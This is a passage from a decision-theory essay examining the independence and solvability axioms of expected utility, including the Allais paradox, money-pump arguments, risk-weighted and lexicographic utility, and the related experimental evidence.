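- *the 10% chance*: $5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose the certain million and the 10% chance. No utilities can produce both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers the certain million has

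u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Someone who prefers the 10% chance has

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

These inequalities contradict each other. A hundred numbered tickets, with one ticket drawn at random, show the common component that cancels out.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
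| Certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Near-certain gamble | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 11% chance | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10% chance | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 1 to 89 give the same prize whichever option the person takes. On the other eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million in one pair to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million in the other, and anyone who prefers the near-certain gamble to prefer the 10% chance of $5 million.

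Savage used a table of this kind in his own defence. When he first met the problem, with smaller sums, he had made the common choices. After arranging the prizes by ticket, he decided that choosing the 10% chance had been a mistake, and changed his choice. He also restated independence without probabilities, as the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the next election should buy it without waiting for the result. More generally, a choice between two gambles should depend only on the circumstances in which their outcomes differ.

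The sure-thing principle alone does not imply expected utility, because an agent may value money differently in different circumstances, such as sickness and health. Fishburn and Wakker show that the principle becomes equivalent to independence when the probabilities are known and the agent cares only about the final probability of each prize. The agent must then be indifferent to swapping the prizes on two equally likely tickets, so the same money has to count equally on both.

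Allais thought the common choices were reasonable. Drawing ticket 100 may feel very different in the two gambles, since someone who took the near-certain gamble has given up a certain million, while someone who took the 10% chance expected to get nothing anyway. This is a reply to Samuelson's argument, because the prize on tickets 1 to 89 changes how it feels to draw ticket 100, even though the person doesn't receive that prize. Defenders of independence can count the disappointment as part of the outcome. The near-certain gamble then risks "nothing, after giving up a million", which differs from plain "nothing", so the choices no longer contradict the condition. As with reduction, this defence can make the condition impossible to test.

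### The common-ratio pair in one stage and two

Allais also proposed a problem in which all the winning probabilities shrink by the same factor. In Fishburn and Wakker's version, people prefer $100 million for certain to a 98% chance of $500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of $500 million to a 1% chance of $100 million. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this type of problem famous in *Prospect Theory* (1979), using less extreme numbers. Their prizes were in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 pounds was about the median monthly family income.

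Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, and 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. With the utility of nothing set to 0, the majority choice in the first problem implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). The majority choice in the second implies 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), or 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000) after multiplying by four. The two inequalities contradict each other, so again no utilities fit both choices.

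Kahneman and Tversky then presented the smaller chances in two stages. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing. Participants had to choose *before* the first stage whether the second would give them 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. The final probabilities are 25% for the 3,000 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for the 4,000, as in the one-stage version.

| Problem | Chose the chance of 3,000 | Chose the chance of 4,000 |
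|---|---|---|
| Certainty against 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 25% against 20%, in one stage | 35% | 65% |
| 25% against 20%, in two stages | 78% | 22% |

Without the two-stage problem, the reversal has two possible explanations. People may multiply probabilities correctly but let a shared chance of nothing change their ranking, which violates compound independence. Or they may keep their ranking when a shared first stage is added but not see that the two-stage problem is equivalent to the one-stage problem, which violates reduction. Under the first explanation, people should choose as they do in the one-stage problem with the same probabilities, and under the second, as they do in the problem with a sure option. The majority choice matched the second prediction. Going by the majorities, then, the pattern that textbooks present as a violation of independence was a violation of reduction.

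A different group of 141 people answered the two-stage problem, so we can't tell from the figures what any one person would have done in all three problems. The choices were also hypothetical. Kahneman and Tversky took the result as evidence that people ignore whatever the options have in common. Someone who does this obeys compound independence without having any particular view about probability, so the result doesn't show that people accept the condition on reflection.

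### Allais choices without a preference

The philosopher Isaac Levi attributed the Allais choices to a failure of completeness rather than of either condition. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) explains that Levi's theory allows an agent's probabilities and utilities to be indeterminate, so the agent sometimes has no ranking of two options. The agent can then make the Allais choices without violating independence.

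Suppose an agent hasn't settled how much better $5 million is than $1 million. It assigns a utility of 0 to nothing and 1 to $1 million, and considers both 1.05 and 2 acceptable for $5 million. The certain million has an expected utility of 1, and the near-certain gamble has 0.995 or 1.09, depending on the utility used for $5 million. In the other pair, the 11% chance of $1 million has 0.11, and the 10% chance of $5 million has 0.105 or 0.20. Each option is better in its pair under one of the two utilities, so the agent may choose either option in each pair. If it takes the certain million and the 10% chance of $5 million, neither choice expresses a preference, and both utility functions satisfy independence.

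Helzner concludes that choices between pairs of options can reveal a departure from expected utility without revealing which assumption has failed. But Levi's reading has trouble explaining the direction of the choices, because it equally allows the same agent to take the near-certain gamble and the 11% chance, a combination that few people choose in the classic problem. A further rule might help, such as taking the option with the better worst prize when utilities don't settle the choice. That rule selects the certain million, but it doesn't help with the other pair, where the worst outcome of both options is nothing.

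### Leading a violator to a worse result

None of this settles whether a *rational* agent may violate independence. Gustafsson writes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that the usual defence of the condition is that a violator facing a series of choices can be forced to act against its own preferences. The economist Peter Hammond developed a general version of this defence in the 1980s. He derived independence from the assumption that what an agent does in any finite decision tree should depend only on the consequences available in it.

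A small tree shows how the argument works. Ana makes the common choices in Kahneman and Tversky's one-stage problems: she prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. She satisfies reduction, and the 20% chance appeals to her enough that she would pay 10 to have it instead of the 25% chance. She knows in advance that the following will happen:

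1. She can pay 10 to commit herself to the 80% gamble, in case she gets to play it, or decline.
2. A draw ends the game with a 75% probability, and she wins nothing.
3. If the game continues and she has not committed herself, she chooses between 3,000 for certain and the 80% gamble.

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay to commit | 20% chance of 3,990, otherwise a loss of 10 |
| Decline, then gamble | 20% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing |
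| Decline, then take the certain sum | 25% chance of 3,000, otherwise nothing |

Ana knows that if she declines and the game continues, she will take the 3,000, because she prefers it to the gamble. Declining therefore gives her a 25% chance of 3,000. Paying gives her a 20% chance of 4,000, less the fee, and she prefers that, so she pays. Yet declining and then gambling would have given her the same chances without the fee, leaving her 10 better off whatever the outcome.

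A cruder scheme works on people who don't look ahead. Someone like Ana starts with the 3,000 that she will get if the game continues, and before the draw she pays to swap it for the 80% gamble. If the game continues, she pays again to swap back. Foresight protects her from this scheme, since she can see that she would reverse the first swap, whereas the scheme with the commitment works because she has foresight.

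The argument also depends on reduction. Most people in Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage problem preferred the 3,000 even before the first draw. They would decline to pay, take the 3,000 if the game continued, and have nothing to regret. The tree can be used to exploit people who violate compound independence, but not people who make the same one-stage choices only because they don't reduce compound lotteries.

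Gustafsson adds that such arguments need different assumptions for different versions of independence. Ana strictly reverses her preference, which makes her easy to exploit. Someone who merely becomes indifferent when both options gain a common component has no reason to pay. The exploiter could first add a small sum to the less attractive option to turn indifference into preference, but this fails with the agent that looks only at the worst prize. If both lotteries can end in nothing, that agent stays indifferent when the top prize gets slightly bigger.

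In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson defends this style of argument at length. A common objection is that looking ahead requires agents to trust that they will choose rationally later, even after they have already done something irrational. He answers it with decision problems in which the recommended choice leaves no further choices to make, so agents who choose rationally never have to rely on that trust. Ana's problem has this form because she makes no further choices once she has paid.

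Another objection is that Ana might dislike "3,990 when I could have had 4,000 for free" more than she dislikes a plain 3,990. If so, she could refuse to pay without changing her preferences between lotteries. Gustafsson answers by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it does in cases like this one. Under this rule, the dispute about Allais depends heavily on what rationality requires. Someone who thinks it reasonable to mind losing a nearly certain million more than losing a long shot will count the two losses as different outcomes and deny that the common choices violate independence.

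Levi's agent doesn't escape criticism by giving up completeness. Gustafsson also offers money-pump arguments for completeness and transitivity, and he finds all of these compelling. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money-pump argument.

### Sticking to a plan

Theorists who reject independence often split it into several principles about choice over time and drop one of them. Segal drops reduction. The philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina keep reduction and drop what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that how rational an option is at some point in a decision tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.

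McClennen's *resolute* agent forms a plan and carries it out. A resolute Ana declines to pay, plans to gamble, and gambles if the game continues. She gets the 20% chance of 4,000 for free, and nobody has exploited her. But at step 3 she turns down 3,000 for a gamble that she seems to like less. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice for this kind of reason. If Ana really prefers the 3,000 at that point, it is hard to see what she gains by keeping to a plan she made before the draw.

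Machina denies that Ana goes against her preferences. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), he argues that the 75% risk of winning nothing still matters after she has survived it. She has borne that risk, so at step 3 she is still choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and she prefers the chance of 4,000. Anyone who asks what she would choose if the game had just begun is assuming that unrealized possibilities don't matter, which someone who violates independence denies.

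His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it but would rather flip a coin than give it to either of them directly, so she prefers a mixture to both of its parts. The daughter wins the flip. The son points out that his mother prefers flipping a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to flip again. She refuses, because he has had his chance. Most people would agree with her, and nobody could exploit her by offering endless flips.

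The example is persuasive partly because fairness makes the past coin toss obviously important. Defenders of independence can say that "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, in which case the mother satisfies independence. Ana has no comparable reason to care about the risk she survived. If a stranger arrived at step 3 with the same two options and no history, then under Machina's theory the stranger could take the 3,000 while Ana gambles, merely because she might have lost earlier and didn't. It is also unclear how far back she should look, since everyone has survived countless risks. The sequential argument therefore depends mainly on whether a danger that has passed can still give someone a reason to choose differently, because if it can't, Ana's preferences cost her money for no benefit.

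### Theories with a weaker condition

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices without appealing to disappointment. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational agent has utilities, probabilities and an attitude towards risk, which determines how much it cares about a gamble's better outcomes relative to its worse ones. Her formula has the form of rank-dependent utility. The agent starts with the utility of the worst prize and, for each step up to a better prize, adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is the agent's *risk function*. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

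Let r(p) = p², with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. The certain million is worth 1. The near-certain gamble has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. The 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. This agent therefore makes both of Allais's choices, as it would with any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99. Raising the chance of $1 million from 99% to 100% adds almost ten times as much value as raising it from 10% to 11%.

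The same risk function produces no reversal in Kahneman and Tversky's pair. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.25 multiplies both squares by 0.0625, so the ranking stays the same. An agent can therefore violate independence in one classic problem and satisfy it in another, and a test that uses only common-ratio pairs would miss this agent's violation.

Buchak proposes her formula as a standard for rational choice, not as a description of how people choose. She holds that a gamble's overall shape, including how bad its worst prize is, can matter to someone who only wants to get what they value. Her agent can be exploited in the same way as Ana. Suppose the agent has an 89% chance of getting $1 million outright, and otherwise chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, it wants to be certain of $1 million. Once it has to choose, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2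 ≈ 1.65, so it would gamble. It would therefore pay a small fee in advance to prevent itself from gambling. A defender of this agent needs either a reply like Machina's or a reason to think the fee is worth paying.

Other theories weaken independence in other ways. In rank-dependent theories, it holds only for lotteries under which the possible circumstances rank in the same order, from worst to best. Chew Soo Hong and Fishburn developed *betweenness* theories in 1983. These keep the condition that a mixture never ranks above both of its parts or below both, which Friedman and Savage had once thought sufficient. Betweenness theories allow the Allais choices but rule out the preferences of Machina's mother. Fishburn and Wakker note that economists mostly built these various theories to describe people's choices, not to say how people ought to choose.

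### How robust the violations are

Recent studies have weakened the case that people reliably violate independence in the ways these theories were built to explain. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and concluded that the effect is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter lists final probabilities instead of describing the lottery in stages. The last condition is consistent with the two-stage problem of 1979. When the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the best and the worst prize, people tend to make the opposite pair of choices.

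The common-ratio effect faces a different problem. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people to name the prize that would make two options equally good, once with the original probabilities and once with all of them scaled down. Independence requires the same answer both times, and the study found no systematic difference. The same participants also made ordinary paired choices, which the study used to show that random error in choosing can produce the common-ratio effect even in people whose underlying preferences satisfy independence. These results undermine the claim that people in general lean towards certainty in a way expected utility can't explain, but they don't show that everyone satisfies independence, because individual departures in opposite directions could cancel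 out.

A third kind of evidence concerns people who deliberately mix. If someone weakly prefers A to B, independence implies that A ranks at least as high as any mixture of the two, because mixing A with B only replaces some of the chance of A with a chance of something no better. Yet people who face the same choice repeatedly often switch between the options, and many will build a mixture when an experimenter lets them. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested whether they actually prefer the mixtures. He recruited 900 people online and gave each 12 pairs of lotteries. Two groups of 300 moved a slider to combine the lotteries in each pair, while the remaining 300 made ten separate choices from each pair, which he converted into a mixture. Participants could also skip a question and receive a lottery they hadn't seen.

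In the second half of the experiment, participants chose between a mixture they had created and one of the lotteries in it. Those who had created the mixture because they preferred it to either lottery should put all the weight on it, while those who had put 70% on lottery A because they usually favoured it should lean towards A again.

In the main slider group, about half of the answers put all the weight on one lottery, as we would expect under independence. Of the genuine mixtures that participants later faced again, only 14.8% fitted a preference for the mixture, fewer than the 18.2% that random answers would produce. Another explanation, a consistent leaning towards one of the lotteries with some randomness, fitted 75.7%. This is only weak evidence for that explanation, because it covers far more of the possible answers, and random answers in the second half would have fitted it 68.5%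 of the time. The evidence against a widespread taste for mixtures is more convincing, although Adeney excluded about a quarter of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions.

A single slider position also may not measure the same thing as a series of inconsistent choices. A participant who sets the slider to 70% has had time to consider the result, and the screen shows the combined lottery as the slider moves. In another study that Adeney describes, people mixed two sums of money, one plainly larger, and more than 70% of the mixtures gave some chance to the smaller sum. Hardly anyone could want that for its own sake, so at least some of the mixing in these experiments probably comes from confusion or curiosity about the slider.

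## Solvability and the trade-off between three ranked options

Independence does not determine whether an agent would risk a bad outcome for a chance of a better one. Solvability requires that some such risk is always worth taking. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then for some probability p it is indifferent between B for certain and the mixture pA + (1−p)C.

### The standard gamble

Suppose Maria prefers $30 to $20 and $20 to $10. An interviewer offers her a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10. Maria takes the $20 when the chance of $30 is 50%, and the gamble when it is 80%. When the interviewer tries chances in between, Maria still takes the $20 at 60%, takes the gamble at 70%, and doesn't mind which she gets at 65%.

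This procedure, the *standard gamble*, measures utility directly. If we set u($10) = 0 and u($30) = 1, the gamble's expected utility equals the chance of $30, so u($20) = 0.65. Going from $10 to $20 adds 0.65 to Maria's utility, and going from $20 to $30 adds only 0.35. Someone who cared only about expected money would be indifferent at 50%.

On any other scale, the matching probability is

p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

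For example, if the utilities are 10, 7 and 2, then p is 5/8. The fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever u(B) lies strictly between the other two utilities, so every agent with an expected-utility representation satisfies solvability.

Solvability guarantees at least one matching probability, but there may be several. Someone who thinks of every chance from 60% to 70% as "about two in three" might be indifferent across that range, and u($20) could then be any number from 0.6 to 0.7. The match is unique if a higher chance of the better prize always makes the gamble better, a condition called *dominance*. Independence and reduction together imply dominance. For example, a 65% gamble and a 60% gamble share a 60% chance of $30 and a 35% chance of $10, so they differ only in the remaining 5%, where the 65% gamble pays $30 and the other pays $10.

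The economist Peter Wakker bases a version of the expected-utility theorem on the standard gamble. In addition to a complete and transitive ranking, he requires *standard-gamble solvability* (a matching gamble exists), *standard-gamble dominance* (a higher chance of the better prize is better) and *standard-gamble consistency*. Consistency means that if Maria is indifferent between $20 and the 65% gamble, she is also indifferent when the gamble replaces the $20 as a prize in a larger lottery. This condition takes the place of independence, and an experimenter can test it by finding the matching gamble, substituting it for the sure prize in a larger lottery, and checking whether the person is indifferent between the original lottery and the new one.

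### The Archimedean condition

The Archimedean condition requires only that some gamble on A and C, with a nonzero chance of each, is better than B and another is worse, not that any gamble matches B exactly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the existence of the better gamble and of the worse one as separate axioms.

For a single trio of outcomes, this condition is easier to satisfy than solvability. Suppose Tom values a gamble between $30 and $10 at its expected payoff, plus $3 whenever he is at least as likely to win $30 as $10. He prefers the gamble to a sure $20 if the chance of $30 is 90%, and prefers the $20 if it is 10%. But no chance of $30 makes him indifferent between the two, because the gamble is worth slightly less than $20 to him just below 50% and jumps to $23 at 50%.

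The difference largely disappears once the condition covers gambles as well as sums of money. Let A be the 50% gamble itself, which Tom prefers to $20. Adding any chance of $10, however small, takes the probability of $30 below 50% and makes the result worse than $20, so Tom violates the Archimedean condition after all. The same reasoning shows that the Archimedean condition yields solvability for any agent with complete and transitive preferences who also satisfies dominance:

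1. By dominance, every chance of $30 that makes the gamble worse than $20 is lower than every chance that makes it better. Some probability p therefore marks the border.
2. If the gamble at p were better than $20, the Archimedean condition would allow a slightly lower chance that was still better, so p would not be the border.
3. If the gamble at p were worse, a slightly higher chance would still be worse, and again p would not be the border.
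4. By completeness, the agent must be indifferent at p.

Dominance also gives the converse, because raising the chance slightly above the matching one makes the gamble better than B, and lowering it slightly makes the gamble worse. Without dominance, the converse can fail. Suppose someone ranks a sure $30 highest and a sure $10 lowest, and is indifferent among everything in between, including a sure $20 and every gamble on $30 and $10. This person's preferences satisfy solvability with every probability strictly between 0 and 1, but violate the Archimedean condition because no gamble is better than $20.

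### Mixture continuity and continuity in outcomes

Herstein and Milnor used a third condition, *mixture continuity*, in 1953. It requires that if the gamble is at least as good as B at every probability in a sequence that approaches a limit, it is also at least as good as B at the limit. The same must hold with "at most" in place of "at least". Tom violates this condition because the gamble is no better than $20 for him at 49%, 49.9%, 49.99% and so on, but is better than $20 at 50%.

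For an agent with complete preferences, mixture continuity implies solvability. The set of probabilities at which the gamble is at least as good as B contains all its limits, and so does the set at which the gamble is at most as good as B. Together, the two sets cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. Two non-empty sets of this kind can't cover an interval without overlapping, and at any probability in the overlap the agent is indifferent between the gamble and B.

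Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, worked out which of these conditions imply others. If preferences are complete and transitive, mixture continuity implies both solvability and the Archimedean condition. Solvability implies the Archimedean condition if, in addition, a third option always ranks between any two that are not ranked equally. Solvability alone doesn't imply mixture continuity, because an agent's valuation could swing up and down ever faster as the probability approached some point, taking every intermediate value without approaching a limit. Independence rules out such valuations, so mixture continuity can also replace solvability in the expected-utility theorem.

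*Continuity in outcomes* requires that slightly changing the prizes, rather than the probabilities, never causes a jump in how good an option is. Chris, who had $29 and wanted a $30 toy, gains far more from his thirtieth dollar than from any other. If his utility jumps at exactly $30, his preferences are not continuous in money, but he can still maximize expected utility and so satisfy solvability. The agent that ranks lotteries by their worst prize satisfies continuity in outcomes but violates solvability. Changing a prize by a cent changes its valuation by at most a cent. But it values a gamble on $30 and $10 at $10 whenever the chance of $30 is below 100%, and at $30 when the chance is 100%, so the gamble never matches $20. Some outcomes, such as holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, have no natural notion of a small change, but solvability still applies to them.

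### The term in measurement theory

The term "solvability" comes from measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent comparisons. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) traces the axiom to a 1964 paper by Duncan Luce and John Tukey and to *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky. Both earlier works deal with options that have several attributes, and the axiom was meant to ensure that certain equations had solutions.

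For flats that differ in size and length of commute, *unrestricted solvability* requires that, for any flat and any other size, some commute makes a flat of that size exactly as good. This is a strong requirement, because even the shortest commute might not make up for a tiny flat. *Restricted solvability* requires such a commute to exist only if one commute would make the second flat at least as good as the first and another would make it at most as good. Solvability for lotteries resembles the restricted version, with the probability p as the adjustable attribute. At p = 1 the gamble is A, which is better than B, and at p = 0 it is C, which is worse.

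Restricted solvability can fail even when the agent is willing to trade one attribute against the other. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent ranks pairs of numbers by their sum, but the second number must be rational. The pair (√2, 0) ranks between (0, 2) and (0, 0), yet no allowed value of x makes (0, x) exactly as good, because √2 is irrational. *Foundations of Measurement* classes solvability as a *structural* axiom because it requires the set of options to be rich enough.

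Veronika Köbberling and Wakker, whom Ghosh and colleagues quote, still prefer solvability to continuity. They argue that solvability is the main empirical content of continuity and that it is more natural to state it openly. But no finite set of answers can refute solvability on its own, because a match could always lie between the probabilities the researcher has tried. Luce and Louis Narens wrote in 1983 that they had once expected weakening the axiom to make little difference to the theory, but had since found that this was false.

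### A penny, a dollar and death

The standard objection to solvability starts with someone who prefers a dollar to a penny, and a penny to death. If she satisfies solvability, there is some probability of death at which she is indifferent between a penny for sure and a gamble that either gives her a dollar or kills her. At any lower probability of death, she would prefer the gamble. Many people's first reaction is that no risk of death is worth 99 cents.

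The required risk can be tiny. If losing her life is as bad for her as losing $10 million, and she values every dollar equally, she is indifferent when the risk of death is about 1 in 10 million. The objection is that she might refuse *any* risk of death, and would then be irrational under solvability.

Her refusal fits *lexicographic* preferences, which work like the order of words in a dictionary. She ranks options by her chance of survival and considers money only to break ties. We can write each option as a pair, with the chance of survival first and the expected money second, counting money as zero if she dies. The dollar is (1, 1), the penny is (1, 0.01) and death is (0, 0). A gamble with probability p of the dollar, and otherwise death, is (p, p).

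1. If p is below 1, the gamble offers a lower chance of survival than the penny, so she prefers the penny, even at p = 0.999999.
2. If p equals 1, the options tie on survival and the gamble offers more money, so she prefers the gamble.
3. This covers every value of p, and she is never indifferent.

She also violates the Archimedean condition, because no gamble with any risk of death is better than the penny.

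But she satisfies independence. When two options A and B are each mixed with the same C, the difference between them in each entry shrinks by the same positive factor. She therefore ranks the mixtures by the same entry, and in the same order, as A and B. For example, adding a 10% risk of death to both the dollar and the penny gives (0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.009). The survival chances are still equal, so she still prefers the option with the dollar.

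Solvability can fail even when a mixture can match the middle option's first entry. Ghosh and colleagues give the pairs (1/2, 1), (1/3, 0) and (0, 1), which a lexicographic agent ranks in that order. A mixture with weight t on the best pair and 1 − t on the worst is (t/2, 1). Its first entry equals 1/3 only when t is 2/3, but the mixture is then (1/3, 1), which the agent prefers to (1/3, 0) because its second entry is higher. The agent therefore prefers the middle pair when t is below 2/3 and the mixture when t is 2/3 or more.

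### Utility with several ranks

Describing such an agent takes a list of utilities for each outcome rather than a single number. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that most of the theorem still holds without continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his result for finite lists, an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent exactly when they can be represented by such lists, compared in order. The agent averages each entry by probability, as in ordinary expected utility. It then prefers the option with the higher average at the first entry where the two options differ, whatever the later entries are. If each list has only one entry, this is the ordinary theory.

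The utilities in a list are less tightly fixed than ordinary utilities. We can choose any zero and unit for each entry, and we can also add any multiple of a higher entry to a lower one. In the penny case, adding five times the chance of survival to the money entry doesn't change the ranking, because money matters only between options with equal chances of survival.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many ranks an agent has or what belongs in each. Shakerinava and colleagues, who propose ranked objectives for AI systems, answer this for a simple case. They assume that one outcome is infinitely bad, meaning that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. If continuity holds among the lotteries without that outcome, two ranks are enough.

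The mathematics behind Hausner's theorem came from his 1952 paper with James Wendel. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) reports that Robert Thrall also applied it to expected utility in 1954 and that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already briefly considered lexicographic utility in their book.

### Everyday risks

Defenders of solvability point out that people regularly risk their lives for small gains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, mention people who cross a busy street to hunt for a bargain or don't bother to fasten a seat belt. Defenders add that if the risk were truly small, such as 1 in 10^1,000, taking it for a dollar seems quite reasonable.

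Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept this, but reply that the question is whether someone who *refuses* must be unreasonable. A requirement of rationality applies to everyone, so defending solvability as one takes more than showing that most people trade small risks for small gains, or are permitted to. And a person's willingness to risk death for a bargain doesn't show that she has an exchange rate for everything else she values.

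People who cross the street may not even be making the trade that solvability describes, because they may treat a tiny risk as no risk at all. Suppose Sam ignores any risk of death below one in a million and refuses to take any larger one for money. He prefers a dollar with a risk of one in two million to a certain penny, and the penny to a dollar with a risk of one in 500,000. He violates solvability because no gamble between the dollar and death is exactly as good to him as the penny. His everyday choices still look like those of someone who satisfies it.

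But Sam's policy violates independence. He prefers the penny to the gamble with the one-in-500,000 risk. Now suppose he has only a 25% chance of getting the option he picks, and otherwise gets a penny. Picking the gamble then carries a risk of one in two million, which he ignores, so he now prefers the gamble. A lexicographic agent avoids this inconsistency, but only by refusing to cross the street for a bargain if crossing adds any risk of death.

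The losses from that refusal add up when the same kind of choice comes up often. Suppose someone turns down a dollar a million times because each dollar carries a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. She has forgone a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this a challenging objection and offer the reply that a single refusal may be reasonable in isolation even if refusing every time would be a bad policy. The reply helps someone who refuses a single dollar but would take the million at that total risk, though it does not defend the policy itself. A fully lexicographic agent does not need the reply, since she would also refuse the million.

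I think the everyday examples therefore make it implausible that most people have lexicographic preferences about survival, but they don't show that such preferences are irrational. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on an online forum, calls the Archimedean axiom the theory's biggest shortcoming as a standard for choice, though not a very limiting one. Galaabaatar and colleagues quote Aumann, who found the axiom very compelling despite the counterexamples but still wanted a theory that could cover lexicographic preferences.

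### Small steps towards a disaster

A more ambitious defence starts from trades that almost everyone accepts. Larry Temkin imagined a series of annual incomes that starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero. For any three neighbouring incomes, it seems clear that some gamble between the highest and the lowest is exactly as good as the middle one. Yet a rich person might refuse to take any risk of losing everything to gain one more dollar. Temkin argued that these two judgements conflict if the ranking is transitive and if replacing a prize with an equally good one never changes the value of a lottery.

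Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that his proof assumed expected utilities, which already guarantee a match for any three ranked options. They supplied a better proof. Suppose there are five outcomes, a to e, ranked from best to worst, and that a match exists for every three adjacent outcomes.

1. Some gamble on c and e matches d.
2. Some gamble on b and d matches c. Replace d in it with the gamble from step 1. The result still matches c, and it can now end in e.
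3. Some gamble on a and c matches b. Replace c in it with the gamble from step 2. The result still matches b, and it too can end in e.

The agent is therefore indifferent between b for certain and a compound lottery that can end in e, the worst outcome, and never gives anything better than a. If every gamble has a 60% chance of the better prize, the risk of e is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. The compound lottery can also end in b or c, so this doesn't quite establish solvability for a, b and e. But it contradicts the idea that a slight gain is never worth any risk of disaster.

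With many steps, the risk can become extremely small. Suppose the incomes start at exactly $1 million and every gamble has even odds. The risk of ending with nothing is then one half multiplied by itself 999,999 times, a decimal with about 300,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit. The proof doesn't require anyone to accept a noticeable risk, so it is an argument only against people who reject every risk, however small.

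Someone who does object to every risk can deny that small steps ever lead from a good outcome to a disastrous one. If losing everything is infinitely worse than being comfortable, or belongs to a higher rank, at least one step in the series must be a huge drop. This is hard to believe about incomes, because nobody can say which dollar makes the difference. A similar series could shorten a life one minute at a time, though death may seem a clearer break.

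Another response is to deny that equally good prizes are always interchangeable, as many critics of independence do. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz instead suspect the assumption behind the easy trades, that every small step has a match. It resembles the premise of the *sorites* paradox, that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. That premise is plausible for each grain, but anyone who accepts it every time ends up calling a single grain a heap. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also show that a stronger version of their suspect assumption leads to the same conclusion without interchanging equally good prizes, so rejecting interchangeability is not a complete solution for someone who finds the stronger version equally natural.

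### Duties that no gain may outweigh

A doctor might hold that no amount of money could justify revealing a patient's secret. She ranks keeping the secret and earning an extra $1,000 first, keeping it without the extra money second, and revealing it last. Solvability requires her to accept some small chance of revealing the secret in exchange for a chance at the $1,000.

If her duty to make a leak as unlikely as possible comes before everything else, it soon determines nearly all her choices. She would have to keep records on paper if that were safer by one chance in a billion, even if a computer would save her hours of work. Money, time and even other patients' comfort would matter only between options with exactly the same chance of a leak, and such ties are rare.

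Her duty might instead forbid her to sell the secret but allow ordinary risks that it gets out in other ways. "A thief steals the records" and "the doctor sells the secret" are then different outcomes, and she can trade a small risk of theft for convenience. Her preferences still violate solvability if she refuses every gamble that would commit her to selling the secret if a certain number came up. But such gambles hardly ever arise in a normal career, so she gives up little by refusing them. Duties like this seem to me a better counterexample to solvability than death, because people can live by them.

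### Options that cannot be compared

Solvability can also fail because the agent can't compare the sure option with some of the gambles. Suppose Lena has a secure job as a translator. She could leave it to try to become a concert pianist, which is her dream, but if she failed she would be unemployed, which she would hate. She would take the gamble if the chance of success were above 80%, and keep her job if it were below 50%. From 50% to 80%, she can't say which option she prefers or that she is indifferent. No probability of success makes her indifferent between the job and the gamble, although she ranks the three outcomes clearly.

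Galaabaatar and colleagues show that gaps of this kind conflict with having both mixture continuity and the Archimedean condition. They use a strong form of the Archimedean condition, in which a strict preference always survives a small enough change in the probabilities. Lena's case shows why the two conditions leave no room for her gap:

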